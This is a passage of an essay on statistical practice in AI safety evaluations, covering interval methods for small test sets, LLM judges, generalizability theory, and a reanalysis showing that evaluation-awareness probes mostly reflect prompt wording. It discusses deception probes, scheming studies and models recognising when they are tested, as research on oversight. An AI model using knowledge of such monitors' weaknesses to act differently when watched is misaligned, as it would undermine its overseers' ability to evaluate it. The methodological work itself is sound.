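But the story is an equally serious problem for people who trust striking results, since few results have been more striking than a horse that appeared to add. Research on ape language in the 1970s went wrong in a similar way. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many scientists took this as evidence that she could combine words. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He watched the videos for hours, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. The counting mattered, but so did looking closely at the raw material, as Recht, Olah and Jermyn all recommend.

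Interpretability has its own examples. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead fish. The paper trains a probe on activations from a language model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. The probe predicts better than chance whether a review is positive, even though the model had learned nothing about reviews. An interval around the probe's accuracy would measure estimation error, but not whether the probe measures what the claim is about, which the paper treats as a separate problem.

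Detailed structure can mislead in the same way. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision, can look highly structured, but Olah and Jermyn concede that much of this structure may come from the image rather than the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which the maps still looked plausible after researchers randomized the network's weights. Running the same analysis on a randomized network can expose such artefacts, and neither an interval nor a striking picture can replace this control.

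### Striking results and selected ones

Selecting the best example does no harm to Hooke's claim that cells exist, but it can mislead readers about how often something happens. Suppose a model writes a suspicious-looking sentence in 1% of transcripts for innocent reasons. A researcher who reads 300 transcripts has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The quoted sentence will look equally striking whether it came from the first transcript or the three-hundredth, which is why Summerfield and colleagues ask authors to include a count of how often the behaviour occurred with each example.

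Perfect scores have the same problem. A probe with a true accuracy of 80% will get 10 of 10 right about 11% of the time. A team that builds 20 such probes for different concepts, and tests each one on ten items, should expect about two perfect scores. If the team writes its paper about those two, the lower bound of 69% loses its usual guarantee because, as Recht himself explains, a confidence interval comes with a guarantee only before anyone has seen the data. The guarantee covers a team that would have reported its result whatever the score.

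### What shared code catches and what it repeats

Hullman asked what critics of error bars would do instead, and Recht answered that he would demand only open code, data and models. He credits machine learning's progress to "frictionless reproducibility", a term from David Donoho's *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). Donoho uses it for a combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges, which lets researchers quickly test and build on each other's work.

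Re-running other people's experiments can expose errors that error bars on the original scores would not. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Rylan Schaeffer (2026) describes a colleague who spent three months trying to improve on min-p, a method for generating text from a language model. The paper that introduced min-p was the 18th highest-scoring submission to a major conference in 2025. The colleague found that he could make almost any method look like the best if he didn't control how much tuning each one received.

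This kind of correction can also be slow. In this case it took months of work, and the conference had already honoured the paper. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that conferences have no robust process for correcting published mistakes.

Reproduction also leaves some errors uncorrected. If the team with the 40 dialogues posts its code and data, anyone who runs them will find that the probe gets 34 right and the baseline gets 30, because the items, the labels and the split are the same. Different random starting points may not change the result either. In *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), Gelman, a statistician, recommends re-running a model from several starting points to get a rough lower bound on its uncertainty. But he points out that some methods, such as least squares, reach the same solution wherever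 they start. So does a linear probe fitted with the usual penalty on large weights. A hundred successful reproductions would not narrow the interval around 85% or correct a wrong label. To learn more, somebody has to write new dialogues or divide the old ones differently, which shared code makes easier.

Research on scheming partly tests Recht's proposal. Summerfield and colleagues praise the field's high standards for releasing data and code, but criticize it for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Recht could fairly reply that many of these studies use closed models and so meet only part of his demand, but an open model would not have supplied the missing controls.

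### Which claims are in dispute

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Gelman (2025), in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, finds the NeurIPS checklist as absurd as Recht does, but says that a bad checklist is no evidence against statistics. In a comment under that post, Hullman objected that Recht had made her sound like a supporter of the checklist. And Recht thinks it is reasonable to ask whether a result is stable across seeds. There is also little dispute over exploratory work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for far more statistics in interpretability but exempts studies that set out to generate hypotheses, which are the studies Olah and Jermyn most want to protect.

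Recht's argument also doesn't count against using statistics to decide whether a model is safe to release. A rule such as the 6% threshold for dangerous checkpoints is a policy that someone sets in advance, which is the use of statistics he defends. He also quotes with approval a passage in which Gelman allows for telling researchers what to do "for safety or public policy reasons". Safety studies often inform release decisions, so this exception covers much of the field.

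That leaves two kinds of claim. The first is that a result generalizes. Both sides think systematic error is a serious danger for such claims, but they disagree about whether reporting an interval makes authors more careful or merely makes them look careful. The second is that one method beats another by a moderate margin. Recht would have the team release its probe for other people to try, while Hullman would also have the team report how uncertain the ten-point lead is. Hullman has the better case for a 40-item test, where that lead is four extra correct answers. Reading those answers won't show whether they were luck, and re-running the code will produce the same four.

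## The view that small test sets need intervals made for small samples

The team with the 40 dialogues could take Hullman's advice and report how uncertain its ten-point lead is, but the usual formula for this is unreliable with so few items. Some researchers who want error bars on every score also object that people calculate them with a method made for large samples. The methods these researchers recommend are nearly as easy to use, and they often show that a result is less certain than it looked.

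### From large benchmarks to small ones

Miller applied methods to language models that other sciences had used for decades. One method adjusts the standard error when questions come in groups. In a reading test, several questions may concern the same passage, so a model may get them all wrong for the same reason. On DROP, a reading benchmark, the standard error for Anthropic's models was 0.44 points when every question was treated as independent, and the adjustment raised it to 1.34 points.

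Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve (the normal distribution), whatever the individual results look like. This requires a large number of questions, as Miller acknowledges, and the benchmarks in Miller's examples have between 164 and 9,622. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, examined tests with fewer questions. They cite AIME, the 15-question mathematics test that Recht used to argue that error bars matter less now, and draw the opposite conclusion. They also point out that a bigger benchmark may be a collection of small ones. For example, FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three problems.

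The normal interval for a score is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where the square root is the standard error. For the team's probe, with *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 40, it is 5.6 points, and the interval runs from 74% to 96%.

With 20 items, this formula produces an interval that extends above 100% for any score from 17 to 19, and again produces one with no width for a perfect score. Bowyer and colleagues calculated intervals for six models on a 20-question test of tool use, and three of the intervals, including GPT-4's, had one of these problems.

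This happens because the formula estimates the standard error from the observed score. If a probe with a true accuracy of 75% scores 85% by chance, the formula gives the smaller standard error of a probe with a true accuracy of 85%, so the score looks more precise as well as better.

### Three alternatives

In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed working in the other direction. For each possible true accuracy, calculate the standard error that a probe with that accuracy would have, and keep the accuracy if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. An accuracy of 71% has a standard error of 7.2 points with 40 items, and 1.96 times that is 14 points, so a score of 85% is only just within reach. At the other end, an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of 4 points and is again 1.96 standard errors from 85%. The Wilson interval for 34 of 40 is therefore 71% to 93%.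 With *z* = 1.96, the general formula is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The Clopper-Pearson interval, the exact interval behind the table of perfect scores, does not use a bell curve. For a probe that gets 34 of 40 right, the interval is 70% to 94%. The lower end is the accuracy at which a probe would get 34 or more right only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the accuracy at which it would get 34 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. For *k* right out of *n*, the ends are the 2.5th percentile of a Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1) distribution and the 97.5th percentile of a Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*) distribution. Beta distributions are a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1.

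The third option is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the researcher believed about the accuracy before the test, and updates it with the results. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the updated distribution (the posterior) is

Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*).

For the probe, the posterior is Beta(35, 7), and its middle 95%, called a credible interval, runs from 71% to 93%. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% chance of being inside this interval, which is what many people wrongly take a confidence interval to mean.

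| Method | Probe, 34 of 40 | Baseline, 30 of 40 | Coverage with 20 items if the true accuracy is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74% to 96% | 62% to 88% | 64% |
| Wilson | 71% to 93% | 60% to 86% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 70% to 94% | 59% to 87% | 98% |
| Beta posterior, flat prior | 71% to 93% | 60% to 86% | 92% |

The differences at 34 of 40 are modest, and moving the lower end from 74% to 71% shouldn't change anyone's mind about the probe. The last column is more worrying. A probe with a true accuracy of 95% will get all 20 items right about 36% of the time, and each time the normal interval will be 100% to 100%, which excludes the true accuracy.

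### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage on simulated datasets, so that they would know the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. On the smaller datasets, the normal and bootstrap intervals contained it much less often than their stated rate, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated rate at every size.

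This design is simple enough to work out exactly. On average, the normal 95% interval contains the true accuracy about 50% of the time with 3 questions, 77% with 10, 87% with 30 and 92% with 100. The Wilson interval contains it 96% of the time on average, even with 3 questions. Most of the normal interval's failures come from tests on which the model got everything right or everything wrong. With 10 questions, two in eleven simulated tests have one of these results, and they account for 18 of the 23 percentage points of failures.

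The simulation favours the Bayesian interval because it draws the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the interval uses as its prior. When the two match, the average coverage has to be 95%. The flat prior may not fit real safety tests. Someone measuring how often a model sabotages its task probably doesn't think a 90% rate is as likely as a 1% rate. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched priors and found that the Bayesian intervals were generally still no worse than the normal ones. The Wilson interval doesn't use a prior, so its success in the same simulation is stronger evidence.

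Clopper-Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues consider them too conservative and prefer Wilson intervals. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer Clopper-Pearson, because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, while Wilson's coverage is only approximately 95%.

Some researchers would say normal intervals are good enough when their assumptions hold. Bowyer and colleagues agree, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse on large samples. For example, when a model gets 8,500 of 10,000 items right, the Wilson and normal intervals differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point. They warn in their title against using normal intervals with fewer than "a few hundred" datapoints. There is no sharp cutoff, since a normal interval is fairly safe with 40 items if the score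 is near 50%, but may not be safe with 200 if the score is near 100%.

Grouped questions are harder to deal with. In another simulation, with questions in groups of five, neither the plain normal interval nor Miller's adjusted version had the right coverage on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own difficulty did. Miller's adjustment uses the groups in the data to estimate how much groups differ, and 10 questions in groups of five contain only two groups.

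### The probe against the baseline

The probe and the baseline classified the same 40 dialogues, so the team can make a paired comparison. Suppose both were right on 28 dialogues, both were wrong on 4, only the probe was right on 6, and only the baseline was right on 2.

In Miller's paired analysis, each dialogue has a difference of 1, 0 or −1, and the standard error of the average difference is √(Var(*d*)/*n*). Here the standard error is 7.0 points, so the interval for the probe's lead runs from about −4 to 24 points. Without pairing, the standard error would be √(5.6² + 6.8²), or 8.9 points, and the interval would run from −7 to 27.

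An exact McNemar test treats each of the eight disagreements as a coin toss, as in the earlier comparison on ten items, so it does not rely on a bell curve. If the methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least as lopsided as this six-to-two split would be 2 × (28 + 8 + 1)/256, or 0.29.

No other pattern of disagreement would have supported the claim. A ten-point lead on 40 items is a net gain of four, and the most favourable case is that the probe wins four dialogues and loses none. The exact *p* is then 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, so this test cannot show at the usual 5% level that a ten-point lead on 40 items is real. Even with no losses, the probe would need to win six dialogues to reach that level.

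Bayesian methods estimate the probability that one model is better than another, which many readers care about more. Bowyer and colleagues do this by drawing random values from each model's posterior and counting how often the first model's value is higher. If we treat the two scores as independent, there is about an 86% probability that the probe really is better. That is some reason to prefer the probe if the team has to pick one today, but there is still about a one in seven chance that the baseline is better.

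### AUROC and low false-positive rates

Suppose the team also finds that its probe has an AUROC of 0.90. The usual formula for the standard error, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, is

√{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)}.

Here *A* is the AUROC, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. *Q*₁ is the chance that two random positives both outrank a random negative, which the formula approximates as *A*/(2 − *A*). *Q*₂ is the chance that a random positive outranks two random negatives, which it approximates as 2*A*²/(1 + *A*).

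With 20 deceptive and 20 honest answers, *Q*₁ is 0.818 and *Q*₂ is 0.853. The numerator is 0.09 + 19 × 0.0082 + 19 × 0.0426, or about 1.06. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.051. The standard error would be only 0.015 if the 400 pairs of answers were independent, but they all come from the same 40 dialogues, and one badly ranked answer can put up to 20 pairs in the wrong order.

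An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side runs from 0.80 to 1.00, and the upper limit is again suspicious. An interval calculated on the log-odds scale, ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)), and converted back stays below 1 and runs from 0.75 to 0.96. Two probes with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85 on such a test set could easily rank in the opposite order on another.

Twenty honest answers are also far too few to measure a false-positive rate of 1%. The table of perfect scores applies in reverse. If the probe flags none of the 20, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 17%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take 368 honest answers without a false alarm. A probe with a true false-positive rate of 10% would flag none of 20 honest answers about 12% of the time.

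The threshold is just as uncertain. With 20 negatives, an observed false-positive rate of 1% or less requires a threshold above the highest-scoring honest answer. The next honest answer is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking of 21, so it has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding that threshold. The expected false-positive rate is therefore about 4.8%, not the 1% at which the team reports recall.

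### Why more answers don't replace more items

Language models usually give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so a team that is short of items can cheaply collect more answers to each. Miller shows how much this helps. If *x* is a model's average score on an item, σ² is the variance of its answers to that item, and the model answers each of *n* items *K* times, the variance of the overall score is

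[Var(*x*) + E(σ²)/*K*] / *n*.

Var(*x*) measures how much the items differ in difficulty, and E(σ²) is the average of σ² over items. Sampling more answers per item shrinks only the second term, while adding items shrinks both.

In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, so Var(*x*) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Sampling two answers per item instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Even an unlimited number of answers would cut it by only two-thirds.

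| Items | Answers per item | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 40 | 4 | 160 | 5.6 points |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 4.7 points |
| 40 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.6 points |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 4.6 points |
| 160 | 1 | 160 | 4.0 points |

In this example, unlimited answers to each of 40 items give exactly as precise an estimate as one answer to each of 120. The benefit of repetition depends on the model, and is almost zero if the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same item. Repetition adds no precision for the team's linear probe, which gives a fixed dialogue the same score every time.

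When an answer is a single token, Miller recommends using the probability that the model assigns to the correct token as the score, which removes the second term without repeated sampling. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, is a poor substitute. In one of Miller's examples, it removes the randomness but makes the model either always right or always wrong on each item, which triples Var(*x*) from 1/12 to 1/4.

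### Which methods work with 15 to 100 items

Bowyer and colleagues tested only a few methods, mostly on answers marked right or wrong. Arawjo (2026) made a broader comparison in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulating tests with 15 to 100 items scored as right or wrong, on a continuous scale, or from 1 to 5. The simulated data came partly from artificial distributions, including deliberately awkward ones, and partly from random subsets of real benchmark results. A free Python package, evalstats, applies whichever method did best for the kind of data it receives, and reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

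For a single right-or-wrong score, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, as Bowyer and colleagues do. For the difference between two methods on the same items, Arawjo recommends Bonett and Price's interval, which adds one imaginary win for each method and then applies a formula much like the normal one. For the probe and the baseline, this turns 6 wins and 2 losses on 40 items into 7 and 3 on 42, and the interval runs from −5 to 24 points. Arawjo also recommends the mid-*p* version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives a p-value of 0.18 instead of 0.29, so the lead is still far from significant.

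Scores on a continuous scale need other methods. For these, Arawjo recommends calculating a *t* interval, which is slightly wider than the normal one, on the log-odds scale so that it can't extend beyond the range of possible scores. For paired scores from 1 to 5, a Bayesian interval did best.

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. They were too narrow in nearly every case, and on paired right-or-wrong data no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. The smooth bootstrap, a variant, worked on the other kinds of data, but its intervals became too wide as samples grew. The bootstrap can only redraw items already in the test set, so if a probe got all 20 right, every redrawn set will also be perfect and the interval will have zero width. Domingues and colleagues used the bootstrap on 3,202 items, so this warning does not apply to their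 work.

Arawjo wrote eight prompts for sorting customer-support tickets, ran them all on 120 tickets with a small Google model, and then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets to simulate a small test set. The highest-scoring prompt in the draw was suboptimal 43% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals for the difference between two prompts contained the true difference 88% of the time. Intervals from BCa, a variant meant to improve on the ordinary bootstrap, contained it only 82% of the time.

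Comparing eight prompts in pairs takes 28 intervals, and with that many, some will be wrong by chance. The Šidák correction widens each interval to about 99.8% coverage so that all 28 should be right together 95% of the time. Even with this correction, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals was wrong about 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the Bonett-Price intervals.

With 20 tickets, the Bonett-Price intervals were also nearly useless for choosing a prompt, since they ruled out the worst of the eight prompts only 3% of the time. With 80 tickets they did so 97% of the time, which is probably too optimistic for new data. If each draw contained 80 different tickets, it included two-thirds of the 120 used as the ground truth, and results would vary more across fresh sets of 80.

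For paired right-or-wrong data, Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried did badly on small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian one. Arawjo disagrees, having found in simulations that the Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage than that Bayesian method, produced fewer false positives, and ran much faster. The Bayesian method also got worse above about 125 items. A likely reason is that it relies on 10,000 random draws from the prior, and fewer of those draws fall near the answer as the data become more informative.

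The two results are compatible. Bowyer and colleagues compared their method with normal and bootstrap intervals, but not with Bonett-Price. They also averaged coverage over many possible true values, while Arawjo gives more weight to the worst case, where a method whose coverage is right on average can still fail. A safety team doesn't know whether its test is one of the bad cases, so the worst case seems the better guide. Bonett-Price is also simple enough to calculate by hand.

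### Scores from an AI judge

All these intervals assume that the scores are correct. Researchers who use a language model as the judge often defend this by showing that the model agrees well with human raters on a sample. Arawjo found that good agreement offers much less protection than they suppose.

The simulations used judges with various biases to compare two conditions that did not really differ. A standard test should wrongly find a difference in 5% of such comparisons. For right-or-wrong scores, one judge still produced false positives about 37% of the time, even though its agreement with humans was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For scores from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a range many researchers would call almost perfect. This is likely because a judge's remaining bias is easier to detect when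 its random error is low, and the test can't distinguish that bias from a real effect.

These rates depend on the biases that Arawjo put in. With an unbiased judge, the false-positive rate stayed at 5%. But language models have such biases, including a preference for longer answers, and fine-tuning can easily change the length of a model's answers. If it does, a difference in judged alignment between two models may be partly due to a difference in length.

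The remedy is prediction-powered inference. Humans score a random subset of the items, and in its simplest form the corrected estimate is

average judge score on all items + average of (human score − judge score) on the subset.

In one demonstration with synthetic data, a judge scored 60 pairs of texts, each text out of 25, to measure the effect of a new writing style. The estimated effect was −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The true effect was an improvement of 1.5 points, but the style also shortened the texts, and the judge favored longer ones. After a correction based on 15 human-scored items per condition, the estimate was 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. An ordinary check would not have revealed the bias, because the judge's agreement with the human scores was 0.83.

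The correction does not make human labels unnecessary. Arawjo advises at least 30 per condition and gives a formula for how many labels a judge is worth:

*N*(effective) = *N*(human) / [1 − ρ²(1 − *N*(human)/*N*)],

where *N* is the total number of items and ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores. With 50 human labels, 1,000 items and ρ² of 0.4, the result is about 81. A fairly good judge that scores 1,000 items is then worth about 31 extra human labels.

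### The 92 pairs of TASTE

These methods can also be applied to TASTE, a benchmark of safety research proposals. Baig and colleagues report a score of 60% for Claude Fable 5 and an estimated 77% for humans. The 60% is an average over two prompt versions and both orders of the proposals, but it corresponds to roughly 55 out of 92.

The Wilson interval for 55 of 92 runs from 49.6% to 69%, so it just includes the 50% expected from guessing. An exact test against 50% gives a *p* of about 0.08. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance and every other model as within two standard deviations of chance. They also warn that each model's interval extends roughly ten points either way, which makes the models hard to rank.

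Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If 19 models guessed independently, at least one would get 55 or more pairs right about half the time. The models answered the same questions and probably share some habits, so the real chance is lower, but the winner's 60% still deserves less confidence than the same score from a model chosen in advance. The improvement with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, is better evidence. Its strength depends on how many answers changed. If 11 pairs went from wrong to right and none went the other way, chance is a very poor explanation. If 30 improved and 19 got worse, *p* would be about 0.15.

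The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers looks better supported. Baig and colleagues could check the human figure on 85 pairs, so its Wilson interval is about 67% to 85%. This interval overlaps slightly with the model's, but the interval for the 17-point difference runs from about 4 to 30 points, which excludes zero. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, human agreement was 83%.

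These calculations treat the pairs as independent, but the 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals, and a single proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. A model that misjudges a proposal used in many pairs may get several of them wrong at once. If the human and model scores were each only as informative as scores on 50 independent pairs, the interval for the gap would run from −1 to 35 points. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap limits what anyone can learn from variations on the test. In one variation, removing the question that had prompted the proposals raised accuracy by 17 points on 18 pairs, which for a single model is a gain of three pairs.

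In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran TASTE on newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 independent pairs, a model would have to get 36 or fewer right, about 39%, for an exact test to distinguish it from guessing. A score between that and 50% is no evidence that a model judges worse than chance. It also doesn't show that newer models are worse than Fable 5, because the interval for Fable 5 already reaches down to 50%.

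A test with even fewer items can sometimes support a firmer conclusion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design machine-learning experiments, using eight open-ended tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less computing power than the best human expert on each task to reach the same result, by an estimated factor of 2.3. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain, but the whole interval is above 1. Each task yields a measurement on a continuous scale, which can provide far more information than one right-or-wrong answer. But Opus 5.5 was the best of 20 models, so its estimate has the same upward bias as Fable 5's 60%.

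## The view that prompts, concepts and models should be counted, not examples

All the intervals calculated for the 40 dialogues apply only to further dialogues from the same source. If the team built its probe with one set of instructions and tested it on one language model, the intervals don't measure how well it would do with other instructions or another model. Yet most safety claims extend to those cases, and papers tend to conclude that probes detect deception rather than that one probe detects it in one model under one set of instructions. Some researchers therefore think that the argument over error bars is about the wrong sample size, and that a study with 400 items and one prompt often has a sample size of one.

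### Clark's fallacy

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about his own field's use of statistics in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Suppose psychologists want to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs. They time 100 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and find a significant difference with a test that treats the people as a random sample. The difference probably holds for other people, but the test treats the 40 words as if they were the whole language. People may have read the nouns faster only because several of them happened to be short. Timing another 1,000 people would make the psychologists surer of the difference, but it wouldn't show whether the difference holds for nouns and verbs in general or only for those 40 words.

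Statisticians call a factor fixed if a study includes every case the researchers care about, and random if the cases are a sample from a larger set. Clark argued that words, like people, are usually a sample. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments that treated words as fixed and found that false-positive rates could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. A test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would then give them at least half the time.

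*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same criticism of brain imaging. It also warns that a popular partial fix, running one analysis across participants and another across stimuli, is better than ignoring the stimuli but still produces too many false positives. The full remedy is a model with crossed random effects, which estimates variation between participants and between stimuli together.

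Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, replied that researchers can often control differences between items through experimental design, for instance by matching the items in each condition. The paired comparison of the probe and the baseline is an example. But researchers can only match items on features they know about, and matching the dialogues does not show whether the result would hold under instructions the study never tried.

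### Dividing up the variance

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory, which extends this reasoning to any number of factors. A facet is a feature of the measurement that the researcher could reasonably have chosen differently, such as the prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to language models that grade text, describes two stages. In a G-study, researchers vary the facets systematically and estimate how much of the variance comes from each. In a D-study, they use those estimates to predict how reliable a score would be with different numbers of prompts, models or runs.

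The theory also separates out interactions. Suppose model A scores 80% with one prompt and 60% with another, while model B scores 60% and 80%. The models have the same average, and so do the prompts, so all the variance comes from the interaction between model and prompt. A researcher who used only one prompt could test thousands of items and conclusively find that one model is 20 points better, but would find the opposite with the other prompt.

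When a study ranks models by giving each one the same *n* items under the same *k* prompts, the reliability of the ranking (the generalizability coefficient) is

Eρ² = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × prompt)/*k* + σ²(model × item)/*n* + σ²(residual)/*kn*].

The first component, σ²(model), is the variance of the models' true averages. The two interaction components measure how much prompts and items change the differences between models, and the residual is the remaining variance. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between models. Researchers often aim for 0.80.

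In an invented study with scores in percentage points, the four variance components are 4, 12, 40 and 1,600. The standard deviation is therefore 2 points for the models' true averages and about 3.5 for the model-prompt interaction. The residual is large because a single right-or-wrong answer gives so little information. With one prompt and 40 items, the coefficient is 4/(4 + 12 + 1 + 40), or 0.07.

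| Prompts | Items | Answers per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 0.20 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.25 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 40 | Unlimited | 0.80 |

With 400 answers, ten prompts and 40 items give almost twice the reliability of one prompt and 400 items. These figures are for ranking models. Researchers estimating a model's actual level must also count the variance from prompts and items that are harder for every model, so the corresponding coefficient, Φ, is usually lower.

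The result also depends on which facets are fixed. If a developer will only ever use one prompt, the model-prompt interaction becomes part of what the developer wants to measure. The same data from 400 items then give a reliability of (4 + 12)/(4 + 12 + 0.1 + 4), or 0.80, instead of 0.20, because the claim covers only that prompt. *Beyond classical metrics*, an introduction to the theory for researchers who record brain activity, explains that reliability is always relative to a universe of generalization, the set of conditions to which the researcher wants to extend the result. The tutorial on language models recommends fixing the models too if researchers are interested only in the specific ones they use.

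### Noël's 36 pairs of framings

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied the theory to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. Researchers often build a direction from the difference between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use, then check how well it separates two kinds of held-out item. The score is the AUROC's distance from 0.5 at the layer where that distance is greatest, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. Two groups had used such scores to study whether larger models are more aware of tests. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that scores rose with size across 15 models, while Manek (2026) found that they fell with size across 11.

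The method does not specify how to word the announcement of a test. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary deployment, then paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing, using identical task text. This gave 36 directions for each model. The main analysis scored these directions on 400 items in four Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

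The table shows three of the 36 pairs. All three use the same evaluation framing, which tells the model that an oversight team is watching a supervised trial. The correlations are with the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
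| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to choose the agent framing would conclude that awareness grows with size, but choosing the private chat would reverse that conclusion. Of the 36 pairs, 21 had positive correlations and 15 had negative ones.

Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. For a study with one pair of framings, the reliability coefficient was 0.018. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and item, so collecting more items would hardly help. Unlimited items would raise the coefficient to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Noël also compared the rankings of the four models using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings agree and 0 when there is no agreement among them. It was 0.066, compared with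 a median of 0.740 in simulated studies whose models really differed.

Because 0.541 is the ceiling for these four models, no number of framings would reach the conventional 0.80. If the models differed by as much as the published scores suggest, about nine pairs of framings would be enough. The correct coefficient for the full study is 0.257. Treating the 36 pairs as independent choices gives 0.629, which is too high because the pairs come from only six framings of each type.

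Published descriptions also leave out choices other than wording, such as which layers to search and whether to drop blank tokens before averaging. Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with one published description, and the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, the largest single component.

### A direction with no content

Noël also found that the test-like items among the 400 are artificial multiple-choice questions, while the others are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. A probe that detects multiple-choice questions would therefore look like one that detects evaluation awareness, and adding more items of the same two types would not reveal the difference.

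To find out how much this mattered, Noël scored directions that contain no information about evaluation. Manek had built directions from 204 questions, each in two versions with the answer letter swapped, by averaging the differences between the two versions' activations. Noël did the same but reversed a random selection of the differences, so that the average had no consistent meaning. Across 200 repetitions, for four models and two prompt formats, these control directions scored on average between 70% and 116% of the published values. They could score well because random directions also pick up some of the difference between the two kinds of item, and because the score uses the best layer and ignores the direction's sign.

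With one prompt format, one of the four models beat its control by at least two standard deviations. With the other format, two of the other models did. Manek's released code includes both formats but doesn't record which one produced the published scores.

Chaudhary and colleagues' result held up better in Noël's reanalysis. Their correlation with model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 when Noël subtracted the part of each score that comes from choosing the best layer. That was the weaker of the two checks, and Noël could not run the stronger one, the control with meaningless directions, on Chaudhary and colleagues' 15 models.

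### How far Noël's result reaches

The main weakness of Noël's study is that it has only four models. If size and score are unrelated, every correlation from −1 to +1 is about equally likely with four models, so mixed signs are unsurprising. Noël acknowledges this and calculates that, if the trends were pure noise, there would be an 83% chance of every evaluation framing showing both signs. Splitting the items in half gives better evidence. A pair's trend on one half predicted its trend on the other, with a correlation of 0.874 after correcting for the smaller number of items. The trends are therefore real features of these framings in these four models, but they may not appear in four others.

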